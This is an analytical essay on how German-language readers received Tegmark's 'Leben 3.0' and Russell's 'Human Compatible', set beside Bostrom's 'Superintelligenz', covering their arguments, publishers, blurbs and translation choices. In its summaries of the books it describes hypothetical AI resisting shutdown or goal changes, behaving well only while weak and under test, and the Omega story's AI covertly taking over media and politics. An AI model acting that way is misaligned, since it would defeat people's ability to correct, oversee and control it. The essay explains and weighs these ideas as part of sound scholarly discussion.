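# How German-language readers received Max Tegmark's "Leben 3.0" and Stuart Russell's "Human Compatible", 2017 to 2020

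## How do Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell each argue that AI could be dangerous?

*Leben 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, and *Human Compatible* (2020), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, are the German editions of two popular books about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Both authors warn that people may one day build machines more capable than themselves and lose control of them. Readers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland had already met that warning in *Superintelligenz* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Newspapers in these countries review such books in the Feuilleton, the arts and ideas pages, which also host intellectual disputes. The three authors reach their common conclusion by different arguments, and whether the physicist and the computer scientist were received more favourably there than the philosopher depends partly on those differences.

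Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell share some vocabulary. A superintelligence is a machine far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI improves its own design, with each version building a better one. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, in a passage that both Bostrom and Tegmark quote. He called the first superintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition raises the control problem, which is how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

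Bostrom, born in 1973, was a professor of philosophy at Oxford and directed the Future of Humanity Institute there when Suhrkamp published *Superintelligenz*, the German edition of his book. He wrote the book for a demanding reader, an earlier version of himself according to the preface, and he hedges heavily. He concedes that many of its arguments are probably wrong, but he thinks the alternatives in the literature are worse, including the usual view that people can safely ignore the subject for now.

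Tegmark, born in Sweden in 1967, is a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who spent much of his career studying the history of the universe. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, and he dedicates *Leben 3.0* to its team. The book has separate chapters on jobs, laws and weapons in the near future, on the next billion years, and on consciousness.

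Russell teaches computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook used at more than 1,300 universities, according to Penguin's edition of *Human Compatible*. The first edition, in 1995, closed with a section on what would happen if the field succeeded, but gave no firm answer. By 2013 Russell thought this might be the most important question facing humanity, and he said so that November in a lecture at a London art museum, where he called success the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. He used the line again a few months later in an article he wrote with Tegmark and two other physicists, Frank Wilczek and Stephen Hawking. Russell's and Tegmark's books are not independent warnings, because Tegmark also read a draft of *Human Compatible* and both men thank the same literary agent,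 John Brockman, for getting them to write.

### Bostrom: a chain of steps

Bostrom opens his book with a fable about a flock of sparrows who decide that an owl would make life easier by helping them build nests and keeping off the cat. Most of them fly off to look for an owl's egg. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should learn to tame an owl first, but the flock's elder replies that finding an egg will be hard enough. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle.

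The argument itself begins with intelligence. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but people have a modest advantage in general intelligence, so the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If a machine had a similar advantage over people, humanity's fate would depend more on the machine than on people.

Bostrom expects superintelligence at some point this century but says nobody can be sure. He points out that since the 1940s forecasters have kept placing human-level machines about twenty years ahead, which is near enough to attract attention and far enough away to leave time for the necessary breakthroughs. He also reports the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of economic growth but gives them little weight. Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every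 6.3 years in industrial ones, so another jump of the same size would mean a doubling roughly every two weeks.

Bostrom insists that the human level is not a natural stopping place for machine intelligence. He compares its progress to a train that will probably rush straight through Humanville without even braking. He relies on I. J. Good's argument that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines.

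Bostrom argues that much depends on how quickly AI advances from human level to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, rival projects have no time to catch up, and the leading project may gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to dominate the world. If it takes decades, several systems may share power, a possibility he discusses in a separate chapter.

Bostrom makes two claims about goals to explain why the winning AI might harm people. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that in principle almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His best-known example is an AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could be brilliant at engineering and strategy and still pursue nothing but paperclips. The second claim is that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful. Whatever an AI's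 goal is, it will usually achieve more of it if it stays in operation, keeps the goal unchanged and acquires more resources and computing power. The paperclip maker could therefore be dangerous to people without hating them, because it could use what they have and could calculate that they might switch it off.

The control problem differs from ordinary engineering in that people seem to have only one attempt. Bostrom writes that an unfriendly superintelligence would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences. Testing a system while it is still weak offers limited reassurance, because at that stage it has good reason to behave well whatever its goal.

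The argument needs every step to hold, and some steps are weaker than others. Orthogonality means that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind, but it does not predict which goals real developers would build in. The most important assumption is that machine intelligence would rise quickly, because a slow rise would leave time to notice and correct errors.

### Tegmark: a story and a choice of futures

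Tegmark approaches the subject from cosmology. He defines life as a process that can maintain its complexity and reproduce, copying information rather than matter. When a bacterium copies its DNA, it creates no new atoms but arranges other atoms in the same pattern. Tegmark says explicitly that he wants a definition broad enough to include future machines, which a definition based on cells would exclude.

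Life so defined comes in three stages. In Life 1.0, evolution produces both the body (hardware) and the behaviour (software). A bacterium, for example, swims towards sugar by following a rule in its DNA rather than one it has learned. Life 2.0 still has an evolved body but designs much of its own software by learning, as people do when they take up French or tennis. Tegmark writes that a person's DNA stores about a gigabyte of information and the connections in the brain about 100 terabytes, so people can learn far more than they inherit. Life 3.0, which does not exist yet, could redesign its hardware as well. The boundaries between the stages blur, so mice might count as 1.1 and people with pacemakers as 2.1. Tegmark writes that many AI researchers expect Life 3.0 within the coming century.

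Tegmark's scheme depends on a claim he develops in the chapter "Materie wird intelligent" ("Matter turns intelligent"). He argues that remembering, computing and learning are patterns in how matter behaves, and that the same pattern can run in different materials, such as brain tissue and silicon. He compares this to the way the same wave equation describes waves in different substances. If he is right, no law of physics restricts intelligence to living cells or limits it to the human level. This doesn't establish when machines could reach that level or how hard they would be to build.

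"Leben 3.0" opens with a story of some 25 pages in which a secret group inside a technology company, the Omega team, builds an AI called Prometheus and trains it to excel at programming AI systems. The team starts it at nine on a Friday morning, cut off from the internet. By that evening it has repeatedly redesigned itself, and version 10.0 begins earning money on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The takings double every eight hours until they reach a million dollars a day. Computer games would pay better, but Prometheus might escape through a game running on customers' machines, so the team sells animated films. Within three months the films bring in 100 million dollars a day. Front companies then sell Prometheus's inventions, and free news channels win the public's trust and later shift its opinions. Parties with the team's slogans win one election after another, and a charitable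 "Alliance" gradually takes over the work of governments. At the end a single power runs the planet, and Tegmark asks what its plan is.

Oddly, Prometheus never escapes in this opening. A few well-meaning engineers take over the world while keeping their machine locked up throughout. A reader who stopped there would worry about who owns a superintelligence, a political concern that is easier to grasp than Bostrom's. Escape comes later, in the chapter on the intelligence explosion. The chapter on goals covers the harder problem of getting a machine to learn what people want, adopt those goals, and retain them through every round of self-improvement. Tegmark admits that nobody yet knows how to build such a machine, or whether it is possible. Robin Hanson quotes this passage in a sceptical review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom* ("foom" is slang for a very sudden intelligence explosion).

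Hanson also quotes Tegmark's reason for acting early. People have always made technology safe by learning from mistakes. They invented fire, messed up repeatedly, and then invented the fire extinguisher. That works as long as accidents stay small. Once a technology is powerful enough that one accident could outweigh all its benefits, the safety work has to come first.

Tegmark devotes a whole chapter of *Leben 3.0* to what might follow a superintelligence, and describes twelve scenarios. In some, people and machines live together in a libertarian utopia, under a benevolent dictator, under a protector god who stays in the background, or with a gatekeeper whose main job is to prevent any rival superintelligence. In others, people control the machine as an "enslaved god", or it keeps them like animals in a zoo, destroys them as a conqueror, or replaces them as a descendant they can be proud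 of. The remaining scenarios contain no superintelligence, because an egalitarian society does without one, a surveillance state like that of *1984* forbids it, humanity returns to pre-industrial life, or humanity destroys itself first. The section after the last scenario is titled "Was wollen Sie?" ("What do you want?").

That question is central to Tegmark's book. He calls the subject the most important conversation of our time and sorts the experts into three camps: digital utopians, who welcome machine successors; techno-sceptics, who think superintelligence too remote to worry about; and his own camp, the "beneficial AI" movement, which wants safety research now. But he asks readers to decide which future they would like before he has shown that any is likely, and on that point his case is weaker than Bostrom's. In Hanson's reading, Tegmark's only grounds for thinking one system could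 suddenly take over are a few suspicions, for instance that there are simpler ways to make a thinking machine than the one evolution took. Tegmark himself calls this scenario controversial and spends the rest of the chapter on slower alternatives.

### Russell: a mistake in the definition

Russell argues that the danger comes from how his own field defines its goal. AI researchers took an old idea about people, that they are intelligent to the extent that their actions serve their objectives, and applied it to machines. Machines have no objectives of their own, so engineers write one in, and the machine optimises it. Russell (2019), in the English original of *Human Compatible*, calls this approach the standard model. Control engineers, who minimise a cost function, and statisticians, who minimise a loss function, use it too. Russell traces the strong links between AI and these disciplines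 in his essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

Russell argues that the standard model fails because people cannot write down everything they care about. King Midas asked that whatever he touched should turn to gold, got exactly that, and starved. The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the lesson to machines in 1960, after watching a draughts program learn to beat its creator. If we use a machine whose operation we cannot effectively interfere with, Wiener wrote, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire. To be safe, then, people must either state the purpose perfectly or keep the power to interfere. Russell thinks they will never manage the first. The standard model undermines the second, because a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since that would stop it from achieving almost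 any objective. Bostrom makes the same point about self-preservation, but Russell reaches it from engineering practice.

Russell gives social media as an early example of the danger. An algorithm told to maximise clicks can learn what each user likes, but he argues that it gets more clicks by changing users so that their behaviour is easier to predict, and people with extreme views are more predictable. He also blames such algorithms for a revival of fascism and possibly the end of NATO, which is far more than this mechanism alone can explain. In the English text he acknowledges that some humans helped the algorithms, but the German edition omits this qualification.

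Russell doubts that superintelligence will arrive in the next few years, but he argues against being confident that it never will. He gives the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who told a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the atom was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard read the report in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

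Russell's remedy is to change the definition so that a machine counts as beneficial to the extent that its actions serve our objectives. Because those objectives are in our heads, the machine cannot know them for certain. Three principles follow: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from what people do. Russell thinks this uncertainty makes the machine safe, and he shows why with a small calculation called the off-switch game.

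A robot, Robbie, can book an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet. Robbie does not know how much she would like the hotel given its price, and considers any value between -40 and +60 equally likely. It has three options.

- It can book at once. The average of the range is +10, so booking is worth +10.
- It can drop the plan, which is worth 0.
- It can tell Harriet the plan and wait. The negative values cover 40 of the 100 points in the range, so there is a 40 per cent chance that she dislikes the plan and switches Robbie off, for a value of 0. There is a 60 per cent chance that she lets it go ahead, and in that case the value lies between 0 and +60, or +30 on average. Waiting is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = +18.

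Waiting is worth 8 points more than booking at once because Harriet can veto the bad cases. These have a 40 per cent chance of occurring and an average loss of 20, so they lower the expected value of booking at once by 8. More generally, if *V* is the unknown value, acting alone yields the larger of 0 and the average of *V*, while waiting yields the average of "*V* or 0, whichever is larger". The second quantity is never smaller, and it is strictly larger whenever Robbie assigns some chance to both a good outcome and a bad one. Under these assumptions, a robot that maximises Harriet's benefit has a positive incentive to let her keep control of the off switch.

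The size of that incentive depends on how unsure the robot is, and a robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) gives an example in which the value of booking ranges from -10 to +90. Booking is then worth 40 on average and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the robot gains half a point by waiting.

Russell acknowledges several complications. If Harriet's time is valuable, a robot that is nearly certain of what she wants should sometimes act without asking her. If she acts against her own interests, it should defer to her less. A self-driving car, for example, should not let a misbehaving two-year-old switch it off on the motorway. In the most serious case, the robot's initial assumptions exclude her true preferences, and it may grow more and more certain of a false belief about what she wants.

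Neth adds two deeper objections. First, the result assumes that the machine values information. This holds for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. But an agent that gives extra weight to worst cases can have reason to refuse information, and no realistic computer can update perfectly. Second, the result assumes that the machine reads Harriet's answer correctly. If it sometimes mistakes yes for no and no for yes, waiting stays the better option in Russell's version of the hotel example until nearly a third of the answers are misread. With Neth's more confident robot, booking at once becomes better at an error rate of about 1.2 per cent. The example therefore shows that uncertainty can produce deference, which the standard model does not offer, but the protection is weakest where a machine is already confident.

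### How the framings differ

Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell all think that superintelligence is possible and that the danger comes from competent machines with the wrong goals rather than from malice. They differ in how they frame that danger, including the authority they claim, the kind of argument they make, the examples they use and the remedy they propose.

| | Bostrom | Tegmark | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
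| Authority | Oxford philosopher | MIT physicist and campaigner | AI professor and textbook author |
| Form of argument | Long chain of hedged steps | Story and scenarios inside a cosmic history | Diagnosis of a design error, with a worked model |
| Examples | Sparrows and owl, gorillas, paperclips | Omega team, bacteria, twelve futures | Social media, King Midas, hotel booking |
| Remedy | Solve the control problem before superintelligence exists | Public debate about goals, and safety research | Machines that are uncertain what people want |

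Newspaper readers may care most about the examples. Bostrom uses fables, animals and thought experiments, while Russell can point to something on the reader's own phone. Tegmark's opening is the most fantastic of the three, but his chapter on jobs and weapons gives even readers who dismiss superintelligence a reason to keep reading. The three also look to different people for a remedy. Bostrom looks to a small number of researchers, Russell to a whole engineering profession, and Tegmark to everybody.

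### Four kinds of resistance

Resistance to such a book can aim at four different targets.

- The premise. Some AI researchers deny that machines will ever reach human level, an attitude that Russell compares to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and promises that the petrol will run out first.
- A step in the argument. Hanson accepts that AI will advance but doubts that one small team could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind.
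- The priority of the risk. It has usually made sense, Hanson also argues, to wait for concrete problems before working to prevent them.
- The author's standing or motives. By 2010 many people worried about superhuman AI, but Russell recalls that most of them were outsiders to the field, which gave a critic an easy reason not to listen.

A review can contain several of these criticisms, as Hanson's does, and some phrases are hard to classify. For example, a reviewer who calls the Omega story science fiction may be denying that such a machine is possible, doubting that it could gain power so quickly, or criticizing the prose.

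## Who published the German editions, and how were they translated and advertised?

Before German-language critics reviewed Tegmark's and Russell's books, publishers had set the format and price, translators had chosen the vocabulary, and copywriters had told readers what to expect. Ullstein in Berlin published *Leben 3.0* in 2017, and mitp, a publisher of computer books in Frechen, near Cologne, published *Human Compatible* in June 2020. Suhrkamp, also in Berlin, had published *Superintelligenz* in 2014. Readers in Austria and Switzerland got the same editions. The library of the Technical Museum in Vienna, for instance, holds the hardcover of Tegmark's book.

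### Editions and prices

| | *Superintelligenz* | *Leben 3.0* | *Human Compatible* |
|---|---|---|---|
| English original | 2014 | 29 August 2017 | October 2019 |
| German edition | Suhrkamp, 2014 | Ullstein, 2017 | mitp, June 2020 |
| Translator | Jan-Erik Strasser | Hubert Mania | Not named |
| Format and price | 480 pages, flexible cover, 19.95 euros (2016 edition) | 528 pages, hardcover, 26 euros | 376 pages, paperback, 15 euros |
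| Later printings | Special edition 2016, fourth printing 2020 | Paperback January 2019, second printing 2019 | None found |

The prices of the Bostrom and Tegmark books come from *Rezensionen* (Eberl and Huber, 2020), a set of short reviews in the German magazine *Physik Journal*. No available source gives the exact day Ullstein published the hardcover or names the translator of *Human Compatible*.

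Knopf published the English original, Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, at the end of August 2017, and Ullstein published the German hardcover within about four months. Mania therefore probably began translating before the American edition was on sale. In his acknowledgements, Tegmark thanks Phillip Helbig for commenting on a draft of the whole book and on the German translation.

The German edition of *Human Compatible* appeared about eight months after the English original. The British paperback came out before the German one, on 30 April 2020, according to *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK* (2020), an announcement by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's own research group in Berkeley. The German date and price come from *Stuart Russell* (2022), a review by Kolossa, a professor in Bochum, Germany, who works on machine learning for speech. She also dates the English original to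 April 2020, but that is when the paperback came out.

The delay mattered more for Russell than it would have for Tegmark. In April 2020 Eberl and Huber could list only the English edition of *Human Compatible*, at 12.18 euros, which was less than mitp would charge for the German one. Many of the programmers and engineers who buy from a computer publisher read English at work, and the keenest of them had no reason to wait for a translation. mitp published the German edition as a cheap paperback, PDF and ePUB, without a hardcover first.

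### Three kinds of publisher

Suhrkamp published Theodor W. Adorno, Jürgen Habermas and much of post-war German theory, so readers expect its books to be difficult. Feuilleton editors have followed its list closely for decades, and they therefore saw Bostrom as a thinker worth covering, even though his subject was computers. Suhrkamp strengthened that impression in 2016 by labelling its special edition of his book a "wissenschaftliche Sonderausgabe" (scholarly special edition). But a critic who expects philosophy from Suhrkamp will judge the book as philosophy, and a reader who only wants to know what AI is will probably choose another.

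Ullstein is a general trade publisher that sells novels, memoirs, politics and popular science. It had already published Tegmark's *Unser mathematisches Universum*, a book about physics, so booksellers and science editors knew him as a cosmologist before he wrote about AI. Science pages, the Feuilleton, news magazines and radio programmes can all cover a book like this, which gives it more chances of attention than a Suhrkamp title. But some Feuilleton critics distrust popular science on principle, and Ullstein's advertising did little to reduce that distrust.

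mitp sells handbooks on programming, networks and similar subjects, and its usual reviewers write for trade magazines and technical websites. A bookseller's page for *Human Compatible* quotes nine notices from 2020, and only one of them, in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ), comes from a national daily newspaper. The rest include *SPS Magazin*, which covers industrial control systems, *Website Boosting*, which covers online marketing, a news site about software for managing buildings, the blog of an IT company, and ekz, a service for public libraries. Publishers supply quotations like these because they are favourable, so the list isn't a complete record. It does show where the review copies were going. The more general titles on the page, *GQ* and *Spiegel Online*, carried their notices in 2021 and 2023.

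A computer publisher suited Russell's reputation. Eberl and Huber recommend his textbook to anyone who wants to understand AI, and list a German edition from 2012 with 1,312 pages at 69.95 euros. Computer scientists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland who had studied from it already knew him. But feuilleton editors seldom look for books in a computer publisher's catalogue, so Russell's book was more likely to get no essay at all than a hostile one. This complicates any comparison of how much resistance the three authors met, since a book that few general critics see will draw few objections from them.

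### Titles and subtitles

Ullstein translated Tegmark's title and subtitle almost word for word, rendering *Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* as *Mensch sein im Zeitalter Künstlicher Intelligenz*. The other two publishers made changes.

Suhrkamp replaced the English subtitle of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, with *Szenarien einer kommenden Revolution* ("Scenarios of a coming revolution"). The new subtitle does not mention dangers and makes the revolution sound certain. Bostrom is more careful in his preface, where he says he does not argue that a breakthrough is close.

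mitp kept *Human Compatible* in English. The phrase is a computing joke, after the "IBM compatible" machines of the 1980s, and it works on mitp's customers without translation. For other readers it has a second meaning, because the German adjective *human* means "humane". The subtitle changed more. Where the British edition has *AI and the Problem of Control*, mitp has *Künstliche Intelligenz und wie der Mensch die Kontrolle über superintelligente Maschinen behält*, roughly "Artificial intelligence and how humans keep control of superintelligent machines". Russell's publishers in Britain announced a problem, and mitp announced instructions, as one would expect from a house that sells manuals. The book is less sure of itself. The last chapter of *Human Compatible* has the title "Problem gelöst?" ("Problem solved?"), with the question mark.

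### The advertising for "Leben 3.0"

Ullstein begins its first blurb for the hardcover of "Leben 3.0" by calling the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a forge of Nobel Prizes. It says that Tegmark works there with the world's leading AI developers, that they have given him exclusive access to their laboratories, and that what he learned is "atemberaubend und zutiefst verstörend" ("breathtaking and deeply disturbing"). It then asks whether the era of humans is coming to an end.

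Ullstein then lists five of the book's twelve scenarios in its own order. The list begins with the conquerors, seventh in the book, who get rid of humanity by methods people do not even understand. It continues with the enslaved god, a return to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish, and self-destruction, "nuclear or otherwise", and ends with the egalitarian utopia, where people and cyborgs live together in peace. Ullstein leaves out the libertarian utopia, the benevolent dictator and the protector god, three of the futures in which people live on beside a superintelligence or under its care.

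The 2019 paperback blurb is calmer. It no longer mentions the Nobel Prizes, the disturbing findings, the end of the human era, the Amish or the nuclear war. Ullstein instead says that Tegmark supplies the basis for "die wichtigste Debatte unserer Zeit" ("the most important debate of our time"). This is still slightly sharper than the book, whose first chapter welcomes readers to the most important *Gespräch* (conversation), because a debate involves taking sides.

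The revision mostly changed adjectives. It kept the five scenarios in the same order, the mention of exclusive access to laboratories, and the claim that Tegmark shows "was die Menschheit erwartet" ("what awaits humanity"). But Tegmark leaves that question to his readers, and nothing in his table of contents corresponds to a tour of laboratories. The closest match is the epilogue, which describes how the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together for meetings in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar in California.

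That epilogue ends with a section called "Achtsamer Optimismus" ("Mindful optimism"), Tegmark's name for the belief that things can turn out well if people plan carefully and work for it. Neither of Ullstein's blurbs gives any hint that he is hopeful. The hardcover blurb presents the reader as a spectator at the end of an era, while the paperback blurb at least mentions a debate. By contrast, in its blurb for Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, Penguin asks what sort of future we want and offers the book as a way into the conversation.

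Penguin also introduces Tegmark as a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, whose work has helped bring research on beneficial AI into the mainstream. The short author note in Ullstein's paperback mentions his two sons, the American Physical Society and the Foundational Questions Institute, another body he helps to run. It leaves out the Future of Life Institute, although the dedication a page or two later is to that institute's team. A German buyer could therefore take Tegmark for a physicist reporting on other people's research, when he was also campaigning for a particular response to it. This made him look more neutral at first, but a critic could later discover his advocacy.

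German publishers were not consistently more lurid than English-language ones. On the 2018 paperback of Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, Penguin asked whether superhuman intelligence would be our slave or become our god. Russell's book was presented more luridly in English than in German.

### The advertising for "Human Compatible"

The British blurb for *Human Compatible* opens with Russell's line about the biggest event in human history, which could also be the last. It then promises to explain why Russell has come to see his own discipline as an existential threat to his species. The story of a leading scientist turning against his own field is a good one, but mitp hardly used it. Its blurb describes a superintelligence as "ein ernstzunehmendes Risiko", a risk to be taken seriously. The line about the last event in human history is still in the German foreword, where customers would see it only if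 they opened the book.

mitp opened with a quotation from the *Guardian*, "Das bedeutendste Buch über KI in diesem Jahr" ("The most important book on AI this year"), and printed its date, 24 October 2019. By June 2020 "this year" was over. The American hardback of *Human Compatible* had begun with the same line, so mitp was probably following a pattern that Russell's publishers already had. But a British newspaper's verdict does a particular job for a small technical publisher, since it tells a bookseller that the book has a public beyond computing.

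The other endorsements in mitp's text come from two computer scientists, Judea Pearl and Yoshua Bengio. The publisher identifies both as winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in their field, and credits Bengio as co-author of *Deep Learning. Das umfassende Handbuch*, a manual it also publishes. The American edition had short tributes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the author and podcaster Sam Harris, and Tegmark. Tegmark's praise would have linked the book to *Leben 3.0*, which had been in German shops since 2017, but mitp didn't use it here.

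The German blurb slightly misrepresents Russell in two ways. Penguin credits him with decades at the forefront of AI research, while mitp credits him with "mehr als einer Dekade", more than one decade. Russell recalls in his first chapter that he was a professor in Berkeley by the mid-1980s, so mitp's figure is true but understates his experience by more than twenty years. mitp also warns that once a superintelligence exists, "we" can no longer simply pull the plug. Russell says this about machines built on the standard model, and a reader of the blurb alone would not guess that he places his hope in the off switch.

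Suhrkamp's blurb for Bostrom's book is more like Ullstein's than the two houses' reputations would suggest. It promises a fascinating journey into laboratories where people are working feverishly on AI, compares humanity's future to that of the gorillas, and ends with a call for collective action "also jetzt!" ("now, then!"), which it describes as the book's "eminent politische Botschaft" ("eminently political message"). It hedges far less than Bostrom's preface, with one "vermutlich" ("presumably") and a mention of possible scenarios. Both publishers used alarm to sell their books and were less restrained than the third, a specialist house. But Suhrkamp asked readers to act together, while Ullstein's first text asked them to be disturbed.

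### Six translation choices

German critics and readers later argued over some words that the translators had chosen, and a few of those words shift the meaning of the original. The published samples and tables of contents have enough examples to show how.

Tegmark's section on making a machine share human goals is headed "Friendly AI: Aligning Goals" in English. "Friendly AI" is a technical term for a machine whose goals match ours. Mania translates it literally as "Freundliche KI", but *freundlich* describes manners, so a reader who has not seen the term explained may think that Tegmark wants polite robots. Strasser's "unfreundliche Superintelligenz", in Bostrom's preface, has the same problem, since it sounds surly rather than dangerous. *Menschenfreundlich*, "friendly to people", is a better form, and Kolossa uses it in her review to describe technology.

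The second half of that heading, *Ziele abstimmen*, has a similar problem. To align a machine's goals with ours is to bring one thing into line with another, but *abstimmen* means to coordinate, and can also mean to vote. Mania's phrase makes the process sound mutual, as if the machine and its makers would both compromise. The corresponding term in the index of *Human Compatible* is "Werteausrichtung", from a verb used for pointing an antenna or lining up chairs. It is uglier but more accurate, because it doesn't suggest that both sides adjust.

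Mania translated "enslaved god" literally, as "versklavter Gott". This kept the moral discomfort of the English, because a reader who hears "enslaved" will wonder whether the machine minds. The blurb adds an article, "Der versklavte Gott", which makes an option on a list sound like the title of a legend. It also uses *sich bemächtigen*, a verb for seizing something by force, to describe how people take control of the machine. Ullstein's copywriter also departed from the translation of "Reversion", Tegmark's scenario in which humanity gives up advanced technology. The book has "Rückfall" (relapse), but the blurb has "Umkehr", which means turning back and, in religious use, repentance. The blurb's word makes the scenario sound like possibly a good idea rather than a misfortune.

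Strasser and mitp's translator both render "control problem" as *Kontrollproblem*. *Kontrolle* can mean power over something, but it is also the everyday word for an inspection, as at a border or on a tram, so *Kontrollproblem* may suggest a lack of supervision. Suhrkamp's copywriter seems to have noticed this and wrote "Kontroll- und Steuerungsprobleme", adding the word for steering. In *Human Compatible*, Russell names control theory as one of the disciplines that share the standard model. German engineers usually call it *Regelungstheorie*, but the translator chose "Kontrolltheorie" and gave the familiar name only in an index cross-reference. This could have annoyed some of mitp's own customers. The readers of *SPS Magazin* build control systems for a living, and Russell's point was that they would recognise their own work.

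*Nachweislich vorteilhafte KI* translates "provably beneficial AI", Russell's name for what he wants to build. The American publisher used the phrase as a selling point, and the Austrian website of the bookseller Thalia (2020) repeats it in English. In computer science, "provable" means that a mathematical proof exists, and the German word for this is *beweisbar*. *Nachweislich* is weaker and means that there is evidence for something. Russell's chapter is about theorems, so the translation understates his claim, though it may have spared him some objections from readers who doubt that anyone could prove it. *Vorteilhaft* is a stranger choice. It means "advantageous", and Germans use it to describe a good deal or a flattering coat. "Beneficial" has a sense of doing good to somebody, which the German foreword conveys much better with "nützlich und dienlich" ("useful and of service").

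Bostrom and Tegmark both quote I. J. Good's 1965 passage about the intelligence explosion, so their German translators worked from the same English sentences. In Suhrkamp's edition of Bostrom, Strasser begins with a definition, "Eine ultraintelligente Maschine sei definiert als", using the subjunctive with which German mathematicians open a proof. In Ullstein's edition of Tegmark, Mania begins with an invitation, "Lassen Sie uns" ("Let us"), as a speaker would to an audience, and each version suits its book. Mania translates Good's "intellectual activities" literally, while Strasser writes "geistige Anstrengungen" (mental exertions), which reads better but implies a strain that a machine might never feel.

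Mania's German is generally more relaxed than the mitp translator's, and he avoids computer English where he can. He translates Tegmark's "bugs" as *Softwarefehler* and *Programmfehler*. The mitp translator keeps "Reinforcement Learning" and "Machine Learning", and has Russell call uncertainty "ein Feature" and not "ein Bug" before explaining in brackets what that means. Someone who works with software will not notice the English terms, but a Feuilleton critic might take them as a sign that the book is meant for other readers.

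The German edition of *Human Compatible* also makes one clear mistake, in the title of an article that Russell relies on. Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which warned about putting the wrong purpose into a machine, appears in brackets as "Ein wenig Moral und die technischen Folgen der Automatisierung", which means "A little morality, and the technical consequences of automation".

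## What did German-language reviewers say about "Leben 3.0"?

No full German-language review of *Leben 3.0* from 2017 to 2020 could be found. Archives may still hold some, especially those of *Die Zeit* in Germany, *Der Standard* in Austria and the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in Switzerland. The lack of reviews does not show whether German-language reviewers were indifferent to the book or approved of it, or which of the four kinds of resistance it met in German. The likely objections are easier to examine because reviewers in Britain and the United States made some of them, and Ullstein's edition contains many of the disputed passages.

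### A physicist writing about AI

*Frankenstein and the Birth of Science* (2018) opens the July 2018 summer reading tips in Physik Journal, a German magazine for physicists and an obvious place for a review of *Leben 3.0*. The short reviews that follow do not include the book. The omission is weak evidence of anything, because a summer list has room for only a few titles and Eberl and Huber listed Tegmark's book in the same magazine in 2020.

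The reviews in Physik Journal are more useful as a sign of how the magazine treated physicists who wrote outside their subject. One of the recommended books is *Nächste Ausfahrt Zukunft* ("Next exit: future"; Cologne, 2017) by Ranga Yogeshwar, a physicist and television presenter. Yogeshwar writes about big data and self-driving cars, and describes a day on which he let outsiders follow everything on his phone. The reviewer, Anja Hauck, noted that he gives no overview of current research, but didn't hold it against him. She enjoyed the mixture of facts and personal experience, and approved of how he avoids technological pessimism despite his doubts. So at least one reviewer at the magazine had no objection to a physicist discussing what technology does to society. But Tegmark asks readers for much more trust than Yogeshwar, who was writing about cars and phones that already existed.

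Ullstein treated physics as a qualification in its hardcover blurb, which describes "the physics professor" Tegmark as showing, on the basis of the latest research, what awaits humanity. That overstates what a physicist is qualified to judge. A physicist can speak with authority about what the laws of nature permit, which is the subject of the chapter on how matter becomes intelligent and much of the chapter on the cosmos. But whether a software company could take over the world's media in a few months is a question about business, politics and programming.

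Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, a review for the British journal *New Left Review*, is much less impressed by Tegmark. He groups *Life 3.0* with other "non-fiction" books, in sceptical quotation marks, that he considers hardly less alarmist than apocalyptic news stories. He also dwells on Tegmark's public image, noting that the cosmologist calls himself "Mad Max" and credits the physicist and bestselling memoirist Richard Feynman with drawing him from economics into physics. Here Impett is challenging Tegmark's standing, which does not by itself rebut the book's argument.

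Tegmark did seek help outside physics. In the acknowledgements of *Leben 3.0*, he thanks the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the philosopher David Chalmers for comments on parts of the manuscript. Jobs and consciousness, which their expertise covers, are two of the subjects where a physicist most needs advice. Others he thanks, such as Toby Ord, Nate Soares and Jaan Tallinn, were already committed to reducing the risks of AI, so they could catch mistakes but were unlikely to ask whether the subject deserved a book.

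### Is the Omega story a forecast?

A reviewer who calls the book science fiction is probably thinking of the story that takes up its first 28 pages, in which the Omega team's AI, Prometheus, makes them rulers of the world. Before the story, Tegmark asks readers whether they believe that superhuman intelligence can ("kann") appear this century, which is a question about possibility. One answer leads to the story and the other straight to chapter 1, on page 39. Since some readers are told to skip the story, it is unlikely to be a prediction on which the book depends. About two hundred pages later, in a short section of the chapter on the intelligence explosion, Tegmark discusses what will actually happen.

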